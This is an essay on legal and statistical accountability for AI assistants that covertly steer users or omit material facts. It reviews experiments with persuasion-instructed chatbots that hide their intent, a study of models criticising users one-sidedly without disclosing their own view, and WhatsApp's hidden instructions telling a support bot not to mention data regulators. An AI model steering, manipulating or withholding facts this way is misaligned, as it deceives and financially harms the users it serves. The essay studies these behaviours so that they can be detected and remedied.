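# Accountability for AI harms that no single user can prove

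## Harms that show only across many users

An AI assistant can harm people by slightly tilting its advice, or by leaving out something they needed to know, without any single conversation looking wrong. The harm becomes visible only when somebody compares many conversations. The usual legal route, in which an injured person comes forward and proves the injury, is therefore mostly closed. Holding the company behind the assistant accountable draws on statistics, consumer and injury law, and methods for testing AI systems.

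Suppose a million people a year each ask an assistant once which savings account to choose. The assistant's provider (the company that develops the model or offers it to users) has a partnership with one bank. An unbiased model would recommend that bank to 20% of them, because it is a good choice for some savers. The deployed model recommends it to 23%. Everyone follows the advice. The extra three percentage points represent 30,000 people, who lose $50 each, or $1.5 million in total.

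A user who is recommended the partner bank reads a few sensible paragraphs in which every statement is true. She can't compare them with the answer an untilted model would have given her, which would probably have been the same. If the tilt only ever adds recommendations for the partner, 200,000 of the 230,000 people who received one would have received it anyway, so the chance that the tilt changed nothing for her is about 87%.

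A user can't learn much by asking an assistant the same question again, because its answers vary. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping queries to several consumer assistants three times each. Two ChatGPT answers to the same query shared only about 18% of their products on average. (The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.) A user therefore can't infer anything from being recommended a different bank on the second try.

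Suppose she asks 50 times, in fresh conversations. An untilted model would name the partner bank 10 times on average and the tilted one 11.5 times, an expected excess of 1.5 recommendations. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count strays by chance, is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. An untilted model would produce 12 or more partner recommendations in nearly three such runs out of ten, so a count of 12 is almost no evidence of a tilt. The expected excess grows in proportion to the number of conversations, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Over a million conversations, the standard deviation is 400 and the expected excess is 30,000. Anyone who knows that the rate should be 20% could then rule out chance as the explanation.

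### Steering, omission and the baseline

The tilt in the example is *steering*, meaning that the assistant's answers systematically favour an outcome the user did not ask for and was not told about. *Omission* means systematically leaving out information material to the user's question. If the assistant never mentions that the partner bank charges for early withdrawals, that is omission, even if the recommendation is otherwise sound.

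The two often go together, and neither requires the assistant to say anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that steers users by choosing which questions to ask. It asks about the attribute on which the favoured product does well, but never about the one the user cares about more. The user answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from her answers, yet she ends up with the worse product. The paper reports a synthetic stress test, so it shows a mechanism but not how often real shops use it. In the savings example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants a branch nearby but not whether she will need the money within a year.

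Providers recognise both problems. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by concealing relevant facts or using selective emphasis. By default it also rules out "lying by omission", which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Both rules depend on something like a purpose, but the definitions above apply even if nobody meant the 30,000 savers to lose their $50.

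Steering and omission are departures from a *baseline*, the answers the assistant would have given, or should have given, without them. Running another version of the model might establish what it would have said without the partnership, but what it should have said is a judgement about good advice. The example assumes a baseline of 20%. A real provider would dispute that number, and might even argue that 23% was right.

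*Group-level harm* is harm that someone can show for a population of users but not for any identified member of it. Some legal scholars call the underlying wrong probabilistic, and distinguish it from wrongs that exist only when many people's cases are added together. It differs from most AI harms that have reached the courts so far, where the victim is known even though causation may be bitterly contested. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reports that families and users have filed dozens of lawsuits linking suicides and psychotic breakdowns to AI assistants. It adds that no system yet tracks AI harms, so every count of reports is a minimum. Such counts would also omit harms that no user can recognise as her own.

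*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes collective harm, which is the sum of what individual members of a group suffer, from societal harm, which damages an interest that everyone shares. The $1.5 million is collective harm. If the tilt also lets a mediocre bank outgrow better ones, savers who never used the assistant have a worse market to choose from, which is closer to societal harm. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of individually lawful AI systems.

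### Three obstacles

People often conflate three separate obstacles to a remedy: nobody notices the harm, nobody can tell which users it affected, and each loss is too small to pursue.

Smuha groups these differently. Under her "knowledge gap problem", the opacity of AI systems keeps people from noticing a harm, demonstrating it, and establishing its cause. Under her "threshold problem", the harm is too small to be worth challenging. The knowledge gap is better split in two, because a harm can be publicly known even when its victims can't be identified.

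Imagine an assistant that never mentions a $4,000 tax relief to people who ask a certain pension question, all of whom could have claimed it. The provider's logs would yield a full list of victims, and $4,000 is worth a lawyer's letter. The only thing missing is someone who has noticed, since people do not miss a relief they have never heard of. (Nor do they reliably spot active promotion: most participants in the experiments of Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, failed to detect it.)

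Suppose a newspaper publishes an internal memo proving that an assistant raised its recommendations of one mortgage lender from 20% to 23%, and that this lender's loans cost $10,000 more than the alternative. Even with the memo public, no borrower can show that the assistant would have recommended a different lender to her without the increase.

Losses can go unrecovered only because they are small. If a shopping assistant adds $2 to every order it places, each customer can prove the charge with her card statement, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon getting $2 back.

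The savings example is hard because it combines all three problems, and each needs a different remedy. Better testing would have helped the pension savers, but it would not help the mortgage borrowers, who already have their memo. The borrowers need a court that accepts proof about a group. The shoppers need someone to pool their claims, or a public authority to act for them.

### Where the tilt comes from

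The 23% could come about in several ways, and the users would lose the same amount each time.

The provider may have done this deliberately, by giving the model a hidden instruction to name the partner or rewarding it in training for doing so. Commercial pressure in that direction is growing. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records that advertising began in the United States in February 2026 and had launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. In it, OpenAI also promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and appear separately, with a label. That may well be true, but a user cannot check it from her own conversations, for the same reason that fifty questions about savings accounts were not enough to show her a bias. If a provider broke such a promise on purpose, though, people inside the company would have decided to do so,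 and there would probably be emails and contracts recording the decision.

Training can also bias a model in ways nobody intended. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 220 contested questions, on topics from student debt to the choice of software tools. The researchers first made each model pick a side. Then, in new conversations, a user raised the same question as a hypothetical, leaned one way, and wanted help thinking it through. The replies criticised her position one-sidedly 46% of the time when she leaned against the model's side, and 16% of the time when she leaned towards it. Of the replies that argued against her, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view of its own.

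All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked to, so a lack of ability does not explain the tilt. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that training sets it, "deliberately or not". They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not examine how any company trained its model. Other language models did the scoring, and the questions concerned opinions and involved no sponsor. The possibility that a tilt is unintended matters a great deal for accountability, because a tilt that a company ordered and one that it never looked for can be identical from outside. In two of the three models whose internals the researchers could manipulate, pushing against the internal signal of disagreement with the user reversed the advice. An unplanned tilt may therefore leave a trace in the model even when the company has no record of it.

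Third parties can also influence an assistant's answers. An advertiser might plant web pages for the assistant to find, or a government might require certain answers. OpenAI lists hidden instructions on a website among the ways a model can go wrong, and acknowledges that local laws may change how its models behave. It also lets companies that build products on its models override the default of objectivity, and concedes that the end user may not know, although some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies. When a company builds a product this way, "provider" covers both the model's developer and the company whose name is on the product. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) propose in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that each layer of the supply chain answer for its own contribution. That seems right in principle, but in the savings example it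 requires finding out which layer added the three points.

The origin of the tilt matters mostly for deciding blame. A provider that chose the tilt deceived its users and should be punished. If training produced it, blame depends on whether the provider ought to have tested for it, and there is a risk that no one will take responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that when lines of accountability blur, harms pass for accidents and victims bear the cost of the "bad luck". One answer it discusses is strict liability, under which a party pays without proof of faulty behaviour, so that the cost falls on those best placed to prevent the harm. If a third party caused the tilt, the provider's blame depends largely on what it could have done. Selling influence over the answers is worse than being fooled by a planted web page or obeying a government that no court can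 reach. The origin matters less for compensation, because the savers are $50 short in every case.

### What accountability requires

Holding a provider to account takes four things: a duty that the provider owed, evidence that it fell short, someone entitled to act on that evidence, and a consequence. OpenAI's advertising promise is a clear public commitment, but without evidence, users can only trust that the company keeps it. Conversely, an auditor might prove the 23% beyond doubt but be unable to hold the provider to account, because no rule or promise stopped it from favouring its partner. Even where both the duty and the proof exist, every user who sues might fail because she cannot show that she lost anything herself.

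Smuha looked to EU environmental law for ways around that last difficulty, because it also deals with damage that no single person can easily claim as her own. She proposed mandatory impact assessments, independent public monitoring, and rights to obtain information and go to court without showing individual harm. Europe now has some of the means to gather evidence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The designation brings independent audits and gives researchers access to data.

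The discussion below takes the four parts in order, after first considering experiments and known cases that bear on whether hidden steering and omission happen outside invented examples. The first part is the duty, which requires deciding what the assistant should have said. Evidence is the longest part and covers outside tests, records of real conversations, rights of inspection, and proof of causation for a group. The last two parts are the parties who can bring a case and the penalties. Insiders who report wrongdoing also supply evidence, but they are discussed after the penalties because a reward for reporting is often a share of the penalty.

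## What experiments and cases show about hidden steering and omission

Outsiders can rarely establish whether a company is steering its users, but researchers can test whether steering would work. In an experiment, they can also know how people choose when nobody tilts the advice, which a user never knows. Salvi and colleagues built an online shop stocked with 5,495 real Kindle titles and asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to pick one book to receive. The shop's software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so without any promotion, about 20% of participants should have picked a sponsored book. This is the same as the partner bank's baseline in the savings example.

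One of the five groups used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models of early 2026. For one of these four groups, the assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. For the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of those three groups also got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and for another, the assistant had further instructions to hide what it was doing.

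Afterwards, participants said whether they had sensed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the shop had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had sensed no bias. The detection score below is the group's average.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
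|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Assistant persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Assistant persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placing sponsored books in search results did not lead people to choose them significantly more often than chance, and replacing the search page with a chat made no significant difference. Instructing the assistant to persuade nearly tripled the rate on all five models. When the assistant hid its intent, its success rate fell by about a third but was still double the chance rate. On the same assumption as in the savings example, roughly half the people who chose a sponsored book when the assistant hid its intent would have chosen one anyway.

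The assistant steered shoppers toward sponsored books mostly without lying. It attached caveats to rival books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave rivals a flat, perfunctory description 42 points more often. These two tactics were better predictors of a shopper choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Still, it suggests that steering is hard to separate from omission in practice, since the shopper hears less about the alternatives.

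It is less clear whether the readers were worse off. They could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept it, with no significant difference between the versions of the shop. Since sponsorship was random, the promoted books were on average as good as the rest. The experiment therefore shows that readers' choices were diverted, but not that they lost out, and a reader with a different novel is better off than a saver who is $50 short. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or around one in seven of those who had kept it. Some may have been reacting to the manipulation rather than reconsidering the book.

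### Whether users notice, and whether labels help

More people noticed the steering in an earlier experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 help people choose between two products in a hypothetical purchase, and varied which product it promoted. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if GPT-4 had promoted the other product. Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants noticed the attempt to steer them. The effect was weaker in that group but still significant.

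Steering is presumably easier to spot with two products than in a shop with thousands of books. How researchers ask also matters. Both of Werner and colleagues' groups faced a steering assistant, so their 61% can't be compared with the share of people who would suspect an honest one. In the bookshop, only 22.3% of the people facing the open persuader, and 14.6% of those facing the concealed one, reported any bias. Most people never thought to be suspicious, but those who reported bias were usually right about which books the persuader favoured.

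In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested adverts written into a chatbot's answers. The chatbot inferred each user's interests from the conversation, picked a matching product from a list of 6,556, and worked it into the reply. Someone asking for a diet plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. The 179 participants used a version with no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. About half of those who saw the labelled version did not notice any advertising. Very few clicked on the label, and several asked the chatbot about the adverts instead.

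Participants rated the replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than the replies without adverts. A later account of the work, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), adds that the adverts made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks. The ratings are rough, with about 60 people in each group, but they are a reason not to rely on customer satisfaction to detect hidden steering, since users may prefer the replies that steer them.

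Labels did little in the bookshop either. The group that saw a warning beforehand and a label on every sponsored book still chose one 55.5% of the time. Strictly, people told about a promotion are no longer being steered, yet most of them chose as if they had not been told. The difference of 5.7 points from the unlabelled group is not statistically significant, though the standard errors are consistent with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one. These results do not show that labels are useless, since labels roughly doubled the detection score and a different design might do more. A label tells the shopper that somebody paid for a product's prominence, but she may not realise that the assistant has also been disparaging the alternatives.

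### Tilts that nobody ordered

The assistants in these experiments were instructed to promote something, but Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model had no such instruction. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues recruited 1,912 people to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the Third World Liberation Front student protests of 1968. Some read GPT-4o's default summaries and others read the Wikipedia entries. Those who read the summaries expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events than those who read Wikipedia, although the information was accurate. Karell describes the shift as moving from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one.

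The researchers attribute the shift to biases the model acquired in training. The comparison shows only that two texts about the same events left readers with different opinions. Calling the difference the model's bias means accepting Wikipedia as the baseline, and a critic could reply that Wikipedia leans the other way. Some influence on readers is hard to avoid, whoever writes the summary. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment with 2,004 people and mock search pages. Those who saw an AI summary had attitudes closer to its stance afterwards than those who saw none.

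Default summaries can also reduce bias. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) finds that AI browsers' summaries of news articles were mostly more neutral than the articles themselves. On Israel and the Middle East, however, the summaries moved 45% of left-leaning articles towards neutral but only 33% of right-leaning ones. Together, these changes shifted coverage of the topic to the right, even though each one made a summary more neutral than its article.

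### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

The best evidence against the more alarming readings of this research is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot platform with the features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people four weeks to get used to the product, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a natural opening came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against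 their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert campaign shifted it by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift alone can't be distinguished from zero, because its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The covert campaign's effect on the broader index of three questions just passed a one-sided significance test.

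Part of the explanation is that the covert group seldom saw the message. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

The rarity of the covert message does not fully explain its small effect. After adjusting for who had received the message, Velez and colleagues estimated its effect at 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats suggested the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The covert remarks naming basic income were also short, with a median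 of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The tenfold gap probably overstates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old when they measured its effect. Among respondents who had an opening for the topic no more than a day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the average. The researchers ran that analysis after seeing the data and caution against reading it causally, but the result is what we would expect if the effect of such remarks fades.

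The covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. This suspicion was too slight to detect in any one user's rating and showed up only across many users. The covert group also reported being less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, since a company that persuades covertly may lose customers. They may be right, but the two groups used the chatbot about equally during the eight weeks.

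### Why shoppers moved and voters hardly did

A shopping assistant can steer users whenever they ask which product to buy, because it has to recommend something anyway. A chatbot steering opinion on basic income has to wait for a relevant conversation, or bring the subject up itself and risk looking odd.

A smaller experiment on the same platform suggests that whether the user is already discussing the subject matters more than whether the subject is a product or politics. During the settling-in period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them had a hidden instruction to present it favourably. The instruction moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect on opinions of basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topic and survey questions were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide.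 But a hidden instruction evidently can shift opinions for weeks when the user is already discussing the subject.

On this view, covert political influence is limited mainly because people seldom ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that about 0.51% of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations. A provider would therefore have far more opportunities to steer users towards a particular bank than towards a particular candidate.

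Other differences probably contributed. Most of the voters already had a view and the chatbot argued against it, whereas the readers had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar novel to another. A changed opinion also has to last through weeks of news and conversation, while a reader picks a book a few minutes after the assistant recommends it. The researchers also made steering easier by asking participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which real shops do not do. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for more expensive purchases, such as financial products, so the 61% figure may not apply to savers who see a sponsored recommendation. But the savings example needs a much smaller effect, and a provider content with three extra points could give its model a far gentler instruction than any used in these experiments.

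### What one percentage point is worth

If a million voters use an assistant that covertly favours one side of a yes-or-no ballot, and the true effect is 1 percentage point, then 10,000 of them change sides and the margin shifts by 20,000 votes. As Velez and colleagues acknowledge, an effect of this size could decide a close vote, though it wouldn't matter in a landslide. For the same million people, the confidence interval runs from 16,000 voters moving away from the favoured side to 37,000 moving toward it.

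The experiment's chatbot argued against each user's position, pushing some people towards basic income and others away from it, whereas a provider trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way. Opponents of basic income moved towards it by 0.057 standard deviations, while supporters moved away by 0.022. This hints that the direction matters, but the experiment did not test how praise for basic income affects people who already support it. The design also made persuasion easier, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue.

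An effect of this size is also hard to detect by asking users what they think. The final comparison had 2,566 respondents, too few to distinguish a 1-point shift from zero. To detect a true 1-point shift four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the same design would need about 37,000 respondents. A large provider has far more users than that, but few outside researchers could recruit so many. Comparing the chatbot's answers may well be easier than comparing its users' opinions, because a covert instruction can persuade users only by changing the text they read.

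Even a precise figure would not settle how large the harm is. A court could award the savers the total of their losses, but there is no comparable sum for a changed mind about basic income. Any injury would be mostly to the fairness of the vote, which also matters to people who never used the chatbot.

### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

These experiments show what an assistant can do to its users when somebody sets it up that way, but not how often companies do so. The best-documented case of an instruction to leave something out involves the support chatbot of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, and came to light largely by accident in October 2026. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports that on 8 October his company, Redact, came across text hidden from readers in the code of a WhatsApp help page. Redact then read all 545 pages linked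 from the help centre and found 102 such blocks on 80 of them. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, notes that the text sat near a page element whose name ended in "LLMInclude" (LLM stands for large language model).

Most of the blocks were routine, and some protected users. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) mentions one telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. But two limited what the chatbot could say about regulators or privacy law. The first concerned people who wanted to delete their account but could not do so in the app because they had lost their phone or number. It told the chatbot to say that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States, and added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."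 The second applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. It told the chatbot to refer legal matters to a qualified professional and not to cite or interpret privacy laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "including when a user raises them directly".

Redact still found both instructions on the pages on 15 October, but all 102 blocks were gone by 18 October. WhatsApp told the magazine *WIRED* that the blocks were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages. A spokesperson added that the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

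That aim is reasonable and explains much of the second instruction, since a company has good reason to stop its chatbot from arguing about the company's liability. It is a weaker defence of the first instruction. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, points out that telling users a competent regulator exists is not legal advice. WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe names the Irish Data Protection Commission and tells users that they may complain to it. These points do not settle whether keeping this information out of the chatbot's answers broke any law.

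Redact sells software for deleting people's old posts and messages, so it gains from stories about how hard deletion is. But other sources support the main facts. The Internet Archive holds a copy of the account-deletion page from 9 October with the instruction and one from 18 October without it, and WhatsApp has confirmed what the text was for.

What the chatbot told users remains unknown. The Hacker News stresses that Redact read the instructions, not the chatbot's answers, and KIberblick reports that Redact did not test whether the chatbot obeyed. The case therefore documents an instruction to omit information, but not an actual omission. The reports also do not establish how long the instructions were in force or how many locked-out users asked about deletion in that time. The instructions may still be in force despite the removal, because the bug WhatsApp described was the appearance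 of the text in public pages, and correcting that need not change what the chatbot receives.

The effect on users is even harder to establish. If the chatbot had suggested complaining to the Irish regulator, a European who had lost her phone might have done so and had her account deleted months earlier, or she might have ignored the suggestion and waited. Even a complete record of the chatbot's answers would not show which users would have complained.

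## Deciding what the assistant should have said

The estimate of 30,000 diverted savers assumes that an unsteered assistant would have recommended the partner bank to 20% of users. If the correct baseline is 22%, an assistant that recommends the bank to 23% of users diverts only 10,000 people, who lose $500,000 in total. If the baseline is 23%, there is no steering. Identifying an omission also requires deciding what the assistant should have said, since every answer leaves out most facts.

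Salvi and colleagues knew the baseline in their bookshop because software picked the sponsored books at random. Real companies don't choose their partners at random, so anyone testing a real assistant has to establish a baseline another way.

### Where a baseline can come from

The most direct comparison is with the same model without the suspected cause. If a hidden instruction tells the assistant to favour the partner bank, an engineer can delete that line, ask the same questions again and count how often the assistant recommends the bank. Everything else stays fixed, so any difference beyond chance comes from the instruction.

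This comparison assumes that somebody can isolate the cause of the tilt and has the access to remove it. Outsiders usually lack that access, and if training produced the tilt, there is no instruction to delete. The provider would have to train a second model or go back to a version from before the partnership, which probably differs in other ways too. The comparison also doesn't show whether the unmodified model gives good advice. If the bank has filled the web with flattering reviews of itself, both versions may recommend it too often, and the comparison will miss that part of the tilt.

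A tester without inside access can instead swap names, which avoids having to decide which product is better. Suppose she describes two savings accounts, one with a higher interest rate and one with free withdrawals, and makes the assistant choose. The higher-rate account has the partner's name in half the conversations and a competitor's in the other half. If names make no difference, the partner must win exactly half the time overall, because it loses as much share with the worse account as it gains with the better one. If the assistant picks the partner 58% of the time when it has the higher rate and 50% of the time when it has free withdrawals, the average is 54%, so the partner's name adds 4 percentage points.

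The swap assumes that a bank's name gives a saver no useful information, which is false if the bank is notorious for ignoring complaints. It also misses any bias that does not depend on the name, so an assistant that emphasizes the value of local branches because the partner has many of them would pass. Real users mostly ask open questions, so the assistant also decides which banks to mention.

Rival models are easy to query, but using their answers as a baseline assumes that they are unbiased and that good models agree. In ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), lawyers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three models named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's third choice was Albert Einstein, while the other two chose Henry Ford. Some of that difference may be chance, since the lawyers seem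 to have asked each model only once, but it doesn't suggest that anyone steered the answers.

The 22% baseline could be the average of two rival assistants that recommend the bank to 20% of savers and a third, which has its own deal with the bank, that recommends it to 26%. The third assistant's steering would then hide two-thirds of the diverted savers. If every rival had such a deal, the comparison could hide all of them. The comparison can also make an honest assistant look steered if its rivals recommend a good bank too rarely. Comparing an assistant with its rivals is therefore more useful for finding suspicious answers than for counting the people affected.

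Experts can judge what the assistant should have said, which may differ from what it would have said without the partnership. A panel of independent advisers might read a sample of savers' circumstances and decide which accounts suit each one. That would catch bad advice common to every model. But the panel may only narrow the choice to three or four acceptable accounts, and a provider could then steer every borderline saver to its partner while keeping each answer defensible. Or the panel may conclude that the partner suits only 15% of savers, when the unsteered model recommends it to 20%. That five-point difference is bad advice that the partnership did not cause.

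A provider can hardly call it unfair to be judged by its own published policy. OpenAI's promise that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers implies that the rate of recommendations should be the same with and without advertising. Most policies are much vaguer, and a promise to be helpful doesn't imply any rate. A provider can also rewrite its policy. If it announces that it favours partner banks, favouring them no longer breaks the policy, but the savers still lose their $50.

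For a commercial tilt, the best baseline is the same model without the deal, because it isolates what the provider did. For a tester outside the company, the name swap is usually the best substitute. A tester should choose her baseline before seeing the results and also report the count under the alternatives, because the provider's lawyers will certainly find the baseline that gives a count of 10,000.

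### A checklist for omissions

Suppose a European user writes that she has lost her phone and number and wants to delete her messaging account. WhatsApp's hidden instructions ruled out recommending a regulator in this situation. If a tester decides what she needed to be told only after reading the answers, it is always possible for the tester to find something missing and for the company to call it trivial. The tester should therefore list the material facts before reading any answers.

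She starts by fixing the user's situation, then collects candidate facts from the law, regulators' guidance and the company's own policies, without consulting the assistant. She keeps a fact only if knowing it could reasonably change what the user does next. For each one, she also writes down what will count as mentioning it. For the lost phone, the list might be:

| Material fact | Source | An answer mentions it if it |
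|---|---|---|
| The company deletes inactive accounts after 120 days | The company's help pages | gives the period, or warns that deletion will take months |
| The user can ask the company directly to erase her data | GDPR, Article 17 | tells her how to send a request without the app |
| The company must normally respond within a month | GDPR, Article 12 | gives the deadline |
| If the company does not act, she can complain to a data protection authority | GDPR, Articles 12 and 77 | names an authority, or explains that one exists |

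The item the company would dispute is the complaint to a regulator. It could argue that a user asking for the first time has not yet been refused, so the regulator can be mentioned later. The tester can add a second question in which the company has already refused. The objection is then weak, because the GDPR requires a company that declines such a request to tell the person that she can complain. A third question could come from someone who still has her phone and only needs to find the right menu. She doesn't need a paragraph on regulators, so including her question keeps an assistant from scoring well by reciting the whole list to everyone.

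Two people should then score the answers independently, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote them. They should score each fact separately, because an overall score can hide a fact that the assistant always leaves out. For example, an assistant that always gives the first three facts and never the fourth would still score 75%.

The checklist and the same-model comparison measure different things. Suppose that, after a refusal, 5% of answers mention the authority when the hidden instruction is in place and 60% do so without it. The instruction accounts for 55 points of the 95-point shortfall. The other 40 points would be missing anyway, and a company that never gave such an instruction could have the same 40-point shortfall.

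### Which departures are wrongful

A gap between the answers and the baseline is a breach only if the provider owed its users a duty. Professional duties to act in a client's interest are the most demanding. An investment adviser in the United States, for example, must avoid or disclose conflicts of interest, and can be in breach even when the advice matches the baseline, because the client was entitled to know who was paying. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes of different customer groups, which comes close to a duty to look for group-level harm. These duties apply to particular professions and regulated firms, so they could bind a bank that puts an assistant on its website, but probably not the maker of a general-purpose assistant that a user asks about savings.

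The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies more broadly, to traders dealing with consumers in general. It prohibits misleading statements and omissions, including a failure to make a commercial purpose clear, if they are likely to lead the average consumer to take "a transactional decision that he would not have taken otherwise". Because the average consumer is a legal construct, an authority enforcing the directive doesn't need to identify a victim, but it does need a baseline for what that consumer would otherwise have decided.

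A provider could reply that a three-point tilt leaves the decisions of 97% of savers unchanged, so the average consumer would have decided the same way. The undisclosed partnership is probably a stronger basis for a claim, because a typical saver who knew of the deal might well have checked elsewhere. The directive also prohibits undisclosed paid placement in search results, whatever its effect on consumers' decisions. It is unclear whether a chatbot's recommendation counts as a search result, though it is easier to argue that it does now that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The directive applies less clearly to the lost-phone case, because leaving a service may well be a transactional decision, but complaining to a regulator is harder to describe as one.

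Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them, another person or a group.

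A $50 loss is hardly a significant harm to one saver. The article's reference to groups allows a regulator to point to the $1.5 million instead, but leaves unclear whether many small losses add up to a significant one. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibition suggest that they can, since they list scale and cumulative effects among the relevant factors. But the Act's preamble describes significant harms as having "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests, and it allows for ordinary, lawful advertising. The savings example would be a weak first case. The mortgage borrowers who each lost $10,000 would be a much better one, even though nobody can identify them. The word "purposefully" is another obstacle where training produced a tilt that nobody wanted.

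In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company deceives consumers if what it says, leaves out or does is likely to mislead reasonable people about something material. The FTC does not have to show that any particular person lost money. American law is also clearer than the AI Act about small harms that affect many people. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show substantial injury, but its 1980 policy accepts that a small harm to a large number of people can be enough.

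A provider that broke an express promise about advertising would therefore face an ordinary deception case. It is harder to say what the law requires of a provider that promised nothing specific, and the FTC proposed an answer in July 2026.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

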